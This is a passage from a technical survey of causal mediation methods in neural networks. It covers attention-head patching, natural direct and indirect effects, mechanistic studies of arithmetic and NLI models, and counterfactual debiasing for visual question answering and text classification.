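| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, a fast gradient approximation to patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr, another learned ranking | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats the fast approximation, but with one setting per model it performs about as well as exact patching of single heads, which ignores joint effects. The result in the first row is better partly because the researchers picked the settings that scored highest on each measure. On average, then, the interactions that distort the ranking of name movers and their backups seem to have little effect on which small set of heads a researcher selects.

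The witnesses also have limited benefit. Pinning all eligible heads lowered all three measures for GPT-2 and Llama. For Qwen3, it improved specificity but lowered the other two. Starting with large sets helped more consistently than pinning, perhaps because a set containing both a head and its backup already prevents the backup from compensating.

JuntaLearner saves time on larger models. On the slowest task with Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching, whose running time grows with the number of attention heads, took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

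### Why natural direct and pure indirect effects need not add up

Some researchers overlook interaction even with a single mediator. *CausalPrune* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to speed up models that answer questions about images by discarding the image tokens that matter least to the answer. It treats the presence of one token as the cause and the model's internal representations of the other tokens as the mediator. It defines the NDE as the effect of adding the token while those representations stay as they were without it. Its NIE is the pure indirect effect, in which the token remains absent and those representations take the values they would have had with it. The paper then states that the total causal effect is the sum of the two.

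With these definitions, the sum leaves out the interaction between the token and the mediator. It would be correct if their effects were additive, but there is little reason to expect this in a transformer, because attention multiplies quantities calculated from different tokens.

Cross-world independence is the assumption that the mediator's value in one situation is independent of how the outcome would respond in another. It lets epidemiologists estimate the average of Y(1, M(0)), but it does not guarantee that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect, because it does not restrict how the input and mediator combine to produce the outcome.

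Substituting the estimates into the formula for the interaction shows this. Under the usual assumptions, including cross-world independence,

average interaction = Σ over m of CDE(m) · [P(M(1) = m) − P(M(0) = m)],

where CDE(m) is the average controlled direct effect with the mediator held at m. Nothing in the assumptions forces this to be zero.

Suppose the unit in the film classifier switches on at random, with a probability of 0.2 for "dull" and 0.7 for "superb", independently of everything else. Cross-world independence then holds. The controlled direct effect is 0.2 with the unit off and 0.5 with it on, so the average interaction is

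0.2 × (0.3 − 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.15.

The NDE is 0.26 and the pure indirect effect is 0.15, which add up to 0.41, while the total effect is 0.56.

A deterministic network is an even simpler counterexample. For a given pair of inputs, the mediator has one fixed value under each input, and a constant is independent of any variable. Cross-world independence therefore holds automatically, yet the original film classifier has an interaction of 0.3.

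The mistake probably has little effect on CausalPrune's results, because the method ranks tokens with gradients and never calculates the NDE or NIE. In a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, leaving out the mediation step lowered the average score only from 63.2 to 63.0.

Interaction between tokens is a more practical concern because CausalPrune scores each token separately but discards many at once, keeping as few as 128 of 1,296 in one experiment. If two parts of an image both show the colour of a car, hiding only one changes nothing, so both could receive low scores and be discarded. Despite any such losses, the method kept 88.8 per cent of the full model's performance on that experiment's benchmarks, compared with 85.2 per cent for the best competing method.

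## Internal effects compared with behaviour on changed inputs

If a model's answers depend on a sum or on the relation between two words, some part of the network should carry that information, and changing that part should change the answers. Researchers have looked for such parts in arithmetic and natural language inference (NLI), sometimes in the same models that input-editing studies had tested, and have usually found them. But a component can carry the right information even when the model often answers wrongly, and a method can find no internal effect for a feature that clearly influences the answers.

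### Operands and results in arithmetic

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) looked for the parts of GPT-J that do arithmetic. Stolfo's earlier study had tested the same model on word problems, but this one used questions without a story, such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", each preceded by two solved examples of the same operation. The mediators were the attention output and the MLP output of every layer at every token. For each pair of questions, they stored one of these outputs during the run on the first question and patched it into the run on the second.

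Let r be the correct result of the first question and r′ that of the second. Let P be the model's probabilities for the second question before patching and P* those after it. The indirect effect is

½ [(P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′)].

The effect is large if the patch makes r more probable and r′ less probable. Because only the mediator changes, this is a pure indirect effect of switching from the second question to the first.

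Three groups of components had large effects:

- the first layer's MLP at the operands' tokens
- attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token
- MLPs around layer 20 at the last token

The first group is unsurprising, because the two questions differ at those tokens. The researchers also used pairs with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, to find out what the other two groups carry. Patching a component that carries the operands should have an effect in both kinds of pair, while patching one that carries the result should have an effect only when the results differ.

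Attention had its largest effect at layer 13 in both cases, but the effect of the late MLPs fell sharply when the result stayed the same. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that attention brings the operands to the last token, where the late MLPs produce the result. The table gives the share of the effect of all MLPs that comes from the late MLPs at the last token, calculated from the logarithm of one plus each effect.

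| Model | Different results | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

Part of this drop may come from the formula. When r and r′ are the same number, the formula reduces to the squared measure used for result-preserving edits of word problems, which shrinks small effects more than large ones. Suppose that two early MLPs each change the relevant probabilities by a factor of 20 and ten late MLPs each change them by a factor of 1.5. The late MLPs' share is then 40 per cent for pairs with different results and 15 per cent for pairs with the same result, even though the factors are the same.

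The location of the peak is better evidence, because squaring shrinks the effects but should not move the peak. Among the last-token MLPs, the largest effects were in layers 19 and 20 when the results differed, and in layers 14 to 18 when they did not.

The late MLPs also matter less when the model has nothing to calculate. Their share was 8.7 per cent when GPT-J only had to find a number in the prompt, as in "Paul has 5 pens and 8 apples. How many apples does Paul have?", and 4.2 per cent for factual questions. In layer 19, half of the 400 most influential neurons were the same for sums written in digits and sums written in words. The overlap was 22 to 23 per cent between sums and number retrieval, and 9 to 10 per cent between sums and factual questions, which is about what chance would produce.

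How well this matches GPT-J's behaviour depends on the measure. On word problems, the model's TCE for the operands was far larger than its DCE when measured by relative change in confidence, but not when measured by change of prediction. The indirect effect also uses relative changes in probability, so GPT-J can have components that raise the probability of the correct result even if it doesn't often give that result as its top answer.

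Accuracy and internal effects rose together in one experiment. After fine-tuning on questions with three operands, Pythia 2.8B answered about 40 per cent correctly, and its late MLPs' share of the internal effect rose from 13.5 to 24.7 per cent. However, the share also rose for pairs of questions with the same result, from 6.7 to 13.6 per cent, so much of the increase may be unrelated to carrying the result.

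### Removing a feature from an NLI classifier

A probe can often predict a sentence's monotonicity from a classifier's activations, but the classifier may not use that information. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested this with a method called amnesic probing:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature from the activations.
2. Delete the directions that the probe relies on.
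3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until probes do no better than guessing.
4. Give the remaining activations to the rest of the classifier and measure its accuracy.

If deleting a feature's directions lowers accuracy more than deleting the same number of random directions, the classifier needed the feature. The paper that introduced the method also concludes that if accuracy does not fall, the classifier did not use the feature.

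Rozanova and colleagues edited the last representation before the classification stage and measured accuracy on NLI-XY. The table gives the results for RoBERTa fine-tuned on HELP, the collection of monotonicity problems. Its accuracy before the edits was 79.8 per cent.

| Feature removed | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change in NLI accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the words | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.06 |
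| Monotonicity | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.09 |
| Both, as a combined label | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.32 |
| Gold label | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.57 |

These results are hard to take literally, because they would mean that the classifier uses neither property. The two properties determine every correct answer in NLI-XY, and RoBERTa with HELP was among the classifiers most sensitive to both when inputs were edited. The last row is even harder to accept, because if a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, its final representation must contain something that tracks the correct answer.

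Rozanova and colleagues therefore argue that the classifier may have used the feature even though accuracy did not fall. They suspect that the representation stores the same information many times and that the method deletes too few directions to remove it all. The usual control, deleting a few random directions, never reduced accuracy either, so it could not distinguish useful directions from useless ones.

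Non-linearity is another possible explanation. After the gold label was removed from the activations, linear probes could no longer predict it, but the classifier's final stage still gave the correct answer 78 per cent of the time from the same activations. Rozanova and colleagues describe that stage as linear. If it were, a linear probe could have predicted the label equally well. But RoBERTa's standard final stage contains a non-linear layer, which may recover information that linear probes miss.

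Removal did change some results. A version of RoBERTa with a different fine-tuning schedule lost 16.5 points of accuracy after removal of the gold label. For roberta-large-mnli, removing the relation raised accuracy from 57.2 to 66.2 per cent. This increase fits the input-level evidence that the model relies too much on the relation and ignores the context, though nobody has tested whether that explains it. Corrections and new errors can also cancel out in the accuracy figure, as the signed effects did in the sugar example.

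The researchers then reversed the procedure in what they call mnestic probing, keeping only the probes' directions and deleting everything else. Accuracy rose steeply with the first few directions for the gold label, the combined label and the relation. For monotonicity, it rose little faster than with random directions. Results with random directions varied so widely that a single random control can mislead. As few as three random directions could match the full classifier or fall far short of it.

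Mnestic probing and the input edits therefore give the same result for the relation but not for monotonicity. This may be because Rozanova and colleagues intervened in the last layer. By then, a classifier may already have combined monotonicity with the relation to reach an answer and would no longer need to represent monotonicity separately. Interventions in earlier layers could test this.

### Swapping a word relation between examples

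In an interchange intervention, researchers copy an activation from one example into the model's run on another and compare the new answer with the one a specific algorithm predicts. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used this method on BERT with a new dataset, MoNLI. Its 2,678 examples are pairs of sentences in which a word in one is replaced by a more general or more specific word in the other. For instance, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but not the reverse.

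BERT trained on SNLI was right on 94.4 per cent of the MoNLI examples without "not" and 2.2 per cent of those with it, so it almost always treated negated sentences as if the negation were absent. After fine-tuning on negated examples, it was right on 90.0 per cent of negated examples with different words. MoNLI includes each pair of sentences in both orders, with opposite labels. If the test set also includes both orders of each pair, BERT was right in both orders for at least 80 per cent of the pairs, and its TCE for reversing the order was at least 0.8.

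A two-step algorithm solves MoNLI perfectly. It finds the relation between the two words, then reverses it if the sentence contains "not". If BERT works this way, one of its activations should represent the relation. Patching in that activation from an example with the opposite relation should reverse BERT's answer, and patching it in from one with the same relation should not change it. These two predictions are internal versions of sensitivity and robustness.

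Geiger and colleagues could read the relation with probes at 34 of the 36 locations they examined. They intervened at the most promising location, the third layer at the hypothesis's substituted word, by swapping activations between all pairs of examples. This took about seven million swaps. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap had the predicted result. The four largest groups they reported had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, about 9 per cent of the dataset in total.

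BERT therefore performs well on new words across a much wider range of examples than the confirmed mechanism covers. The researchers note that BERT may represent the relation elsewhere, or in different places for different inputs, and that their search could have missed larger groups. The criterion is also strict, since one unexpected result keeps two examples out of the same group.

They calculate that groups of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely if each swap affected the answer at random. That baseline is too easy to beat, because the algorithm predicts no change for half of all swaps, and swapping activations between similar sentences may often change nothing whether or not BERT follows the algorithm. The swaps that reversed the answer as predicted are stronger evidence, and all four groups contained many of them.

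#### Information that a network does not use

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) gave this method a formal basis in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They call an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables always have the same results as interventions on the matching parts of the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers hypothesise that it starts by adding the first two. For the input 1, 2, 3, it outputs 6. If they replace the supposed partial sum with the one from the input 4, 5, 6, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

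They also constructed a small network in which probing gives the wrong impression. For inputs i, j and k, it has three internal units:

- i + j
- i + j + k
- k

The output copies only the second unit. A probe would recover the partial sum i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit would never affect the output.

The main experiment compared BERT with a BiLSTM, an older type of network, on MQNLI. This dataset contains sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT scored 88.5 per cent and the BiLSTM 46.3 per cent. The dataset's labels come from an algorithm that works out the relations between matching phrases and combines them step by step. For each relation, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly, swapped activations between every pair, and looked for the largest group of examples in which the swaps gave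 the predicted results.

For nearly every relation, Geiger and colleagues found sizeable groups for BERT and much smaller ones for the BiLSTM. BERT, the more accurate model, therefore also followed the algorithm more closely. Because the groups were restricted to correct answers, the BiLSTM's frequent errors do not directly explain the difference. Probes found the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location they examined, but interventions had the predicted effect at only a few.

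However, the researchers had also taken the unusual step of training BERT on the correct relations between the shorter phrases within each example. Without this training, its accuracy fell to 54.5 per cent. A classifier that learned only from whole sentences might not represent the relations in the same way. The researchers also tested one relation at a time, so the experiments do not show that BERT combines all of them as the algorithm does.

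### Predicting errors from causal features

If a model answers correctly because it has computed a certain variable, failing to compute it should predict an error. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used this idea to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer wrongly. They tested the predictions on familiar prompts and on altered versions that lowered the model's accuracy.

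| Task | Alterations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Names from another language; rephrased text | 98% | 83%; 71% |
| PriceTag: is a price between two limits? | Another currency format; typing errors | 96% | 91%; 80% |
| RAVEL: factual questions | Another language; different solved examples | 90% | 86%; 78% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions | Different option symbols; distracting text | 65% | 60%; 55% |
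| UnlearnHP: following an instruction | Longer prompt; rephrased text | 97% | 96%; 92% |

For each task, the researchers started with an algorithm from earlier research and searched for its variables in the network. Their search method, Distributed Alignment Search, learns a set of directions such that swapping only the part of the activation along those directions produces the algorithm's predicted output. It selects directions by their effect on the answer, whereas amnesic probing selects them by how well they predict a label.

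Huang and colleagues then compared four ways of predicting whether an answer is correct:

- **Confidence scores** use the probabilities of the model's own output.
- **Correctness probing** trains a linear probe on activations from correct and incorrect answers.
- **Value probing** trains a probe to identify the value of a causal variable and uses the probe's certainty as the score.
- **Counterfactual simulation** takes the variable's value from the new prompt, patches it into several prompts that the model answered correctly, and checks whether the outputs change as the algorithm predicts.

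In PriceTag, one variable could be whether the price exceeds the lower limit. If the value from a new prompt has the right effect when inserted into the old prompts, the model has probably made that comparison correctly for the new prompt.

Each method's score is the probability that a random correct answer ranks above a random incorrect one (AUC-ROC), so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On familiar prompts, the choice of features made little difference. Averaged over the five tasks, correctness probing scored 0.90 with causal variables and 0.88 with the last token of the prompt. The scores were identical on four tasks, probably because the causal variable was at the last token.

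On altered prompts, the averages were 0.78 for causal variables, 0.71 for the last token and 0.72 for the probabilities of the first output tokens. Causal variables did not really improve results on MMLU or UnlearnHP, where researchers know only part of the mechanism. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for 8 of the 10 alterations. The table shows five of them, with confidence scores calculated from the first tokens or the answer tokens, whichever did better.

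| Alteration | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variables | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, another currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different solved examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
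| UnlearnHP, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |

Value probing performed worse than the paper's abstract suggests. It averaged 0.75 on altered prompts and beat the best non-causal method for only 4 of the 10 alterations.

Huang and colleagues found that, in general, the better they could control the output through a representation, the better that representation predicted correctness. But some representations in early layers had strong causal effects and predicted correctness poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model could read both price limits correctly and then compare them wrongly. Replacing its representations of the limits would change its answer, but their presence would not reveal the mistake.

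### Both kinds of evidence on the same items

Geiger, Richardson and Potts measured behaviour and internal effects with the same BERT model and dataset, and Huang and colleagues did the same with Llama. Neither study reports a TCE or a DCE. The two NLI studies by Rozanova and co-authors both tested roberta-large-mnli and a version fine-tuned on HELP, using examples from NLI-XY. They report separate averages, so readers cannot tell whether editing the text and editing the activations affect the same examples.

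*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to comparing individual items. It rewrites the same MMLU questions in six ways and predicts which correct answers will become incorrect. The prediction uses three quantities: how strongly the model preferred its original answer, how far the rewrite shifts the activations entering a block of layers, and how much those layers enlarge or reduce the shift. The prediction also works for questions and types of rewriting not used to fit it. The paper measures these quantities but does not intervene on them, so it does not identify which part of the shift changes the answer.

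*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) intervenes on a model's internals to measure the smallest edit that changes the meaning of its response. Across three open models and five question-answering datasets, incorrect responses generally needed smaller edits than correct ones. However, an answer that is stable under internal edits could still change when someone rewords the question.

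The choice of internal measure also affects the comparison. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) examines answers, activations and attention heads after changes to the text. The ranking of these changes depends on the metric and is only partly consistent across models. In a matched comparison of adversarial text, behavioural and internal measures both showed that the text disrupted the models, but this agreement did not indicate a single mechanism.

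Measuring both on the same pairs could settle whether a high DCE comes from a shortcut or from imperfect skill, which input edits leave open. Suppose a model's answer to Mark's problem changes from 25 to 26 when the numbers of trees change from 12 and 13 to 9 and 16. A researcher could run the new problem with the late MLPs fixed at their values from the original problem. If the answer returns to 25, the change depended on the part of the network that produces the result, which suggests a mistake in the calculation. If it stays at 26, the operands affected the answer by another route, as they would with a shortcut. The researcher would also have to check that other components were not compensating for the patch.

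## Subtracting the direct effect of a shortcut from a prediction

Some researchers also use direct effects to correct a model's answers. They estimate how much a shortcut adds to the score of each possible answer, subtract that amount, and choose the answer with the highest remaining score. This correction happens after training, when the model gives its answer, whereas fine-tuning on a collection such as HELP reduces reliance on shortcuts by changing the model.

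### Questions that suggest their own answers

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about an image. The question alone often makes one answer likely. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on an early dataset, always answering "tennis" to questions about sports was right about 40 per cent of the time, and always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" was right about 90 per cent.

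The question also contains information that a model should use. "What color are the bananas?" makes "yellow" a likely answer, which is misleading if the bananas in the photo are green, but it also rules out answers that aren't colors, such as "two". Niu and colleagues want to remove the bias toward "yellow" and keep the restriction to colors.

The causal diagram has four variables: the question Q, the image V, the answer A, and the "multimodal knowledge" K that comes from combining question and image. Arrows run from Q and V to K and from K to A. Q and V also have direct arrows to A, and the one from Q is the shortcut. Its natural direct effect (NDE) is the change in an answer's score when the model receives the question while V and K stay as they would be without any input. Subtracting the NDE from the total effect (TE) leaves the total indirect effect, which here includes the direct influence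 of the image.

### Three branches and a subtraction

An ordinary VQA network has no separate parts that correspond to these arrows, so Niu and colleagues build a model with three branches. For every candidate answer, one branch calculates a score z_q from the question alone, another a score z_v from the image alone, and the third a score z_k from both. During training, the question-only and image-only scores each have to predict the correct answer, as does the combined score. One of the two rules for combining them, called SUM, is

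h(z_q, z_v, z_k) = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The other rule, Harmonic, multiplies σ(z_q), σ(z_v) and σ(z_k) to get a number m, and then takes log(m/(1 + m)).

The branches cannot process a missing input, so a constant c replaces the score of any branch that lacks one. It is the same for every answer, as if the model were guessing evenly. The corrected score is

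TE − NDE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c).

The score with no input at all, h(c, c, c), is part of both effects and cancels.

As an invented example, suppose the photo shows two green bananas, the rule is SUM and c is 0.

| Answer | z_q | z_v | z_k | Score with all inputs | Score with question only | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.31 | −0.69 | 0.38 |
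| Two | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4.02 | −4.02 | 0.00 |

Before the correction, the model answers "yellow". Afterwards it answers "green", because only "green" gains from the image.

If the model just added the three scores, the subtraction would leave z_v + z_k − 2c. The question's score, z_q, would cancel out, and researchers could get the same answers by deleting the question branch. Taking log σ of the sum preserves some influence of z_q, but not always in the intended direction. Suppose the photo supported "yellow" and "green" equally, with z_v + z_k equal to 1 for both. The corrected scores would be 0.03 for "yellow" and 0.38 for "green". The model would choose "green", so the SUM rule can penalise an answer for being common.

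RUBi, an earlier method, uses a different rule. It multiplies z_k by σ(z_q) during training and then discards the question branch. Niu and colleagues show that this amounts to predicting from the pure indirect effect. Using the total indirect effect instead gives (z_k − c)σ(z_q), so a higher question score raises the score of any answer whose z_k exceeds c. *Supplementary Materials for "Counterfactual VQA"* (2021) shows the benefit for the question "Is this area large or small?" RUBi's top answers were "old", "yes" and "no", while the corrected version gave "small" a probability of 94.6 per cent. The correction also made some answers too vague, such as "vegetables" where RUBi had answered "peas".

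### Accuracy on shifted and ordinary test sets

The main test is VQA-CP v2, which rearranges the VQA v2 dataset so that the usual answer to each type of question differs between training and testing. The table gives accuracy as a percentage for two existing VQA networks, UpDn and S-MRL, with and without the full method under the SUM rule. The last column gives accuracy on VQA v2 after retraining the networks on that dataset.

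| Model | VQA-CP, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| UpDn, corrected | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 | 63.54 |
| S-MRL | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 | 63.10 |
| S-MRL, corrected | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 | 60.94 |

The method raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points on the shifted test and lowered it by at most about 2 on the ordinary one. Less than half of the gain came from the subtraction. When Niu and colleagues trained all three branches but answered with the question-and-image branch alone, S-MRL rose from 37.09 per cent in their own rerun to 48.27. The subtraction added the remaining 6.78 points. With the Harmonic rule, under which the question's score comes closer to cancelling, the subtraction added only about 2 points.

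Most of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where VQA-CP is easy to exploit. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, point out that answer frequencies are roughly reversed between training and test, so if "yes" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, "no" is usual in the test. They wrote a program that ignored the image and guessed at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training for questions with the same first few words. It got 83 per cent of yes/no questions right. Their paper appeared just before *Counterfactual VQA* and does not test it, but the SUM rule penalises common answers, which this test set rewards.

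Teney and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods on the "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work. On these, the corrected UpDn scored 1.1 points below the published figure for the ordinary model, while the corrected S-MRL scored 2.4 points above it. Compared with Niu and colleagues' own reruns of the ordinary models, the two improved by 3.3 and 4.0 points, much less than the headline figures.

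They also argue that retraining on VQA v2 hides losses in accuracy. Its answers are more balanced, which leaves less of a shortcut to subtract. A fairer check is to hold back some of the VQA-CP training data and test the same trained model on it. In the supplement, S-MRL with the SUM rule scored 57.86 per cent on such data, whereas Teney and colleagues had measured 64.73 for an ordinary UpDn. UpDn with the Harmonic rule scored 65.47, and still reached 49.74 on the shifted test. Although these figures come from separate studies and partly from different networks, they suggest that the milder correction did little harm to accuracy on familiar data, while the largest gains on VQA-CP sacrificed it.

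### The choice of reference value

The constant c stands for "no input", and the corrected answer can depend entirely on its value. The next table shows the banana example recalculated with three values of c.

| c | Yellow | Green | Two | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.13 | −0.31 | −4.02 | Yellow |
| 0 | −0.08 | 0.38 | 0.00 | Green |
| −5 | 6.87 | 9.69 | 9.98 | Two |

When c is high, the question-only score is close to 0 for every answer, so there is almost nothing to subtract. When c is very low, the scores still differ between answers, because log σ(x) is close to x when x is very negative. This contradicts Niu and colleagues' argument that a very low c also leaves the bias in place because the question-only score falls towards minus infinity for every answer. In the example, the low value overcorrects, and the model answers a question about colour with a number.

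Niu and colleagues learn c during training. They choose the value that brings the question-only probabilities as close as possible to those from the full input, on the hypothesis that the two distributions should be about equally sharp. They justify using one constant for all answers by saying that a person who knew nothing about the question would make a wild guess. They also tested two alternatives on S-MRL, with these accuracies on VQA-CP:

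| Reference value | SUM | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every answer | 55.05 | 51.27 |
| Following the frequency of answers in training | 38.06 | 46.29 |
| Learned separately for each answer | 27.52 | 31.27 |

The ordinary model scored 38.46, so under the SUM rule both alternatives were worse than no correction. This is a good practical reason to use a single constant. But the comparison only shows which reference gives the best accuracy on a test set where penalising common answers helps, so it does not establish that a single constant represents the absence of an image.

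### Whether the branch measures the model's own shortcut

For the three-branch model, the NDE is exact by construction, because the question branch is the direct path from question to answer. But the NDE may still omit much of the model's reliance on the question. The branch that calculates z_k also receives the question, and nothing prevents it from ignoring the image. If that branch learned to favour "yellow" for every question about bananas, the preference would be classed as multimodal knowledge in the diagram, and the subtraction would not remove it.

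The question branch also has its own classifier, trained to predict answers from questions. It therefore measures how informative questions are in the training data, which can differ from how an ordinary VQA network uses them. Training the branches together should reduce this problem, because there is less need for z_k to learn what z_q already supplies. The ablation supports this, as the question-and-image branch did much better on VQA-CP after joint training than the ordinary network. A more direct check would pair each question with an unrelated image and measure how strongly z_k still favoured the usual answer.

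Later researchers have tried to improve the estimate of the bias. *A Robust Dual Debiasing VQA Model Based on Counterfactual Causal* (2024) uses separate branches for two types of language bias. *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (2022) adds a module that uses intermediate sub-tasks to learn the bias more accurately in stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text supports or opposes something. A better-trained branch may capture the bias in the data more fully, but it is still a separate estimate.

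### Masked inputs in text classification

Another solution is to estimate the bias with the trained classifier itself. Qian, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing*, train a classifier in the usual way and run it three times for each document:

- on the full document, which gives the scores f(x)
- with every word masked, which gives f(x̂), the classifier's preference for certain labels regardless of the text
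- with only the main content words masked, which gives f(x̃), the influence of the remaining words

A keyword-extraction tool selects the content words, which make up about 62 per cent of the text on average. The corrected score is f(x) − λ̂f(x̂) − λ̃f(x̃). Qian and colleagues choose the weights λ̂ and λ̃ by searching between −2 and 2 for the values that work best on validation data.

This approach doesn't need a separate branch, but it still requires choosing a reference. For the fully masked document, it uses the average representation of all training documents, which is closer to a typical document than to an absent one. The partly masked texts are also unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may respond to the masking as well as to the remaining words.

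The weights also weaken the causal reading. If the fully masked document is the reference, the total effect is f(x) − f(x̂) and the direct effect of the context words is f(x̃) − f(x̂). Their difference is f(x) − f(x̃), which corresponds to λ̃ = 1 and λ̂ = 0. Any other weights give a tuned correction rather than the total effect minus the direct effect. Removing the label-bias term, as the strict formula requires, lowered the average score by 2.96 points for one classifier and 5.85 for another.

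Qian and colleagues tested four classifiers on 11 datasets using macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives every category equal weight. The average rose from 28.46 to 36.01 for the weakest classifier and from 68.55 to 69.82 for RoBERTa, the strongest. More than half of RoBERTa's average gain came from a single dataset of financial texts, and its score fell on two others. Because f(x̂) is the same for every document, subtracting it changes each label's score by a fixed amount. Lowering the scores of common labels relative to the rest can raise macro-F1 even if the classifier relies on misleading words as much as before.

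The correction worked only when applied after training. A classifier trained on the corrected scores performed like an ordinary one, presumably because the network could learn to offset the subtraction.

Tian and co-authors apply a similar idea to natural language inference and fact verification in *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning*, where they remove bias as a direct effect. They report better results on bias-sensitive test sets without a loss on ordinary ones, but they also changed the training procedure, so the subtraction may not explain all of the improvement.

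### Multimodal language models

*Beyond Spurious Signals* (Wu, Huang and Wu, 2025) extends the subtraction to both text and images in two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-4B. The models detect sarcasm and classify sentiment in posts that combine text with a picture. In the sarcasm data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs are disproportionately common in sarcastic posts, so a model can learn to treat them as signs of sarcasm.

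They use a multimodal model to find and mask the meaningful parts of the text, and attention weights to find and alter the important parts of the image. What remains is supposed to be the spurious context. They compare three methods:

- **MID** subtracts two sets of probabilities from the normal prediction, one from the leftover text without the image and one from the leftover image without the text. A search on validation data sets the two weights.
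- **MCTD** changes only the training. It adds examples that contain just the spurious context, labelled with the wrong answer, so that the model learns not to infer the right answer from it.
- **MME-JD** trains a general model and two "experts", one for image bias and one for text bias. Another model, the router, decides which experts to use for each post.

Wu and colleagues call the corrected prediction the NDE because they treat the spurious context as the mediator and the meaningful content as the direct path. Niu and colleagues use the same name for the bias they remove.

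The table shows accuracy as a percentage. The baselines are earlier methods that correct only for text bias (TFCD for sarcasm and MCIS for sentiment) and the same models after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | Sarcasm, Qwen2-VL | Sarcasm, InternVL2.5 | Sentiment, Qwen2-VL | Sentiment, InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 86.74 | 85.76 | 69.79 | 71.02 |
| Text-only correction | 87.55 | 85.96 | 71.02 | 71.08 |
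| MID | 87.68 | 86.34 | 71.46 | 71.52 |
| MCTD | 88.13 | 86.26 | 70.79 | 71.52 |
| MME-JD | 88.42 | 86.84 | 72.08 | 71.86 |

MID beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.5 to 1.7 points, but its advantage over text-only correction was at most 0.44, which is less than the variation between its runs. On sentiment, it lowered Qwen2-VL's macro-F1 from 61.15 to 60.68. MID needs three passes through the model per answer, while MCTD needs one.

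MME-JD had the highest accuracy in every column, but it is the least like a causal subtraction because it adds the outputs of the chosen experts. Its router sent 2,233 of 2,409 sarcasm examples to the general model alone, so nearly all of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning should come from the other 7 per cent of examples.

Qwen2-VL's accuracy on sarcasm would be 92.40 per cent with a perfect router, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of the method's potential. But they define the ideal choice of experts by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the correct label under each input. That choice depends on information about the correct answer, so a real router could not count on reaching the same accuracy.
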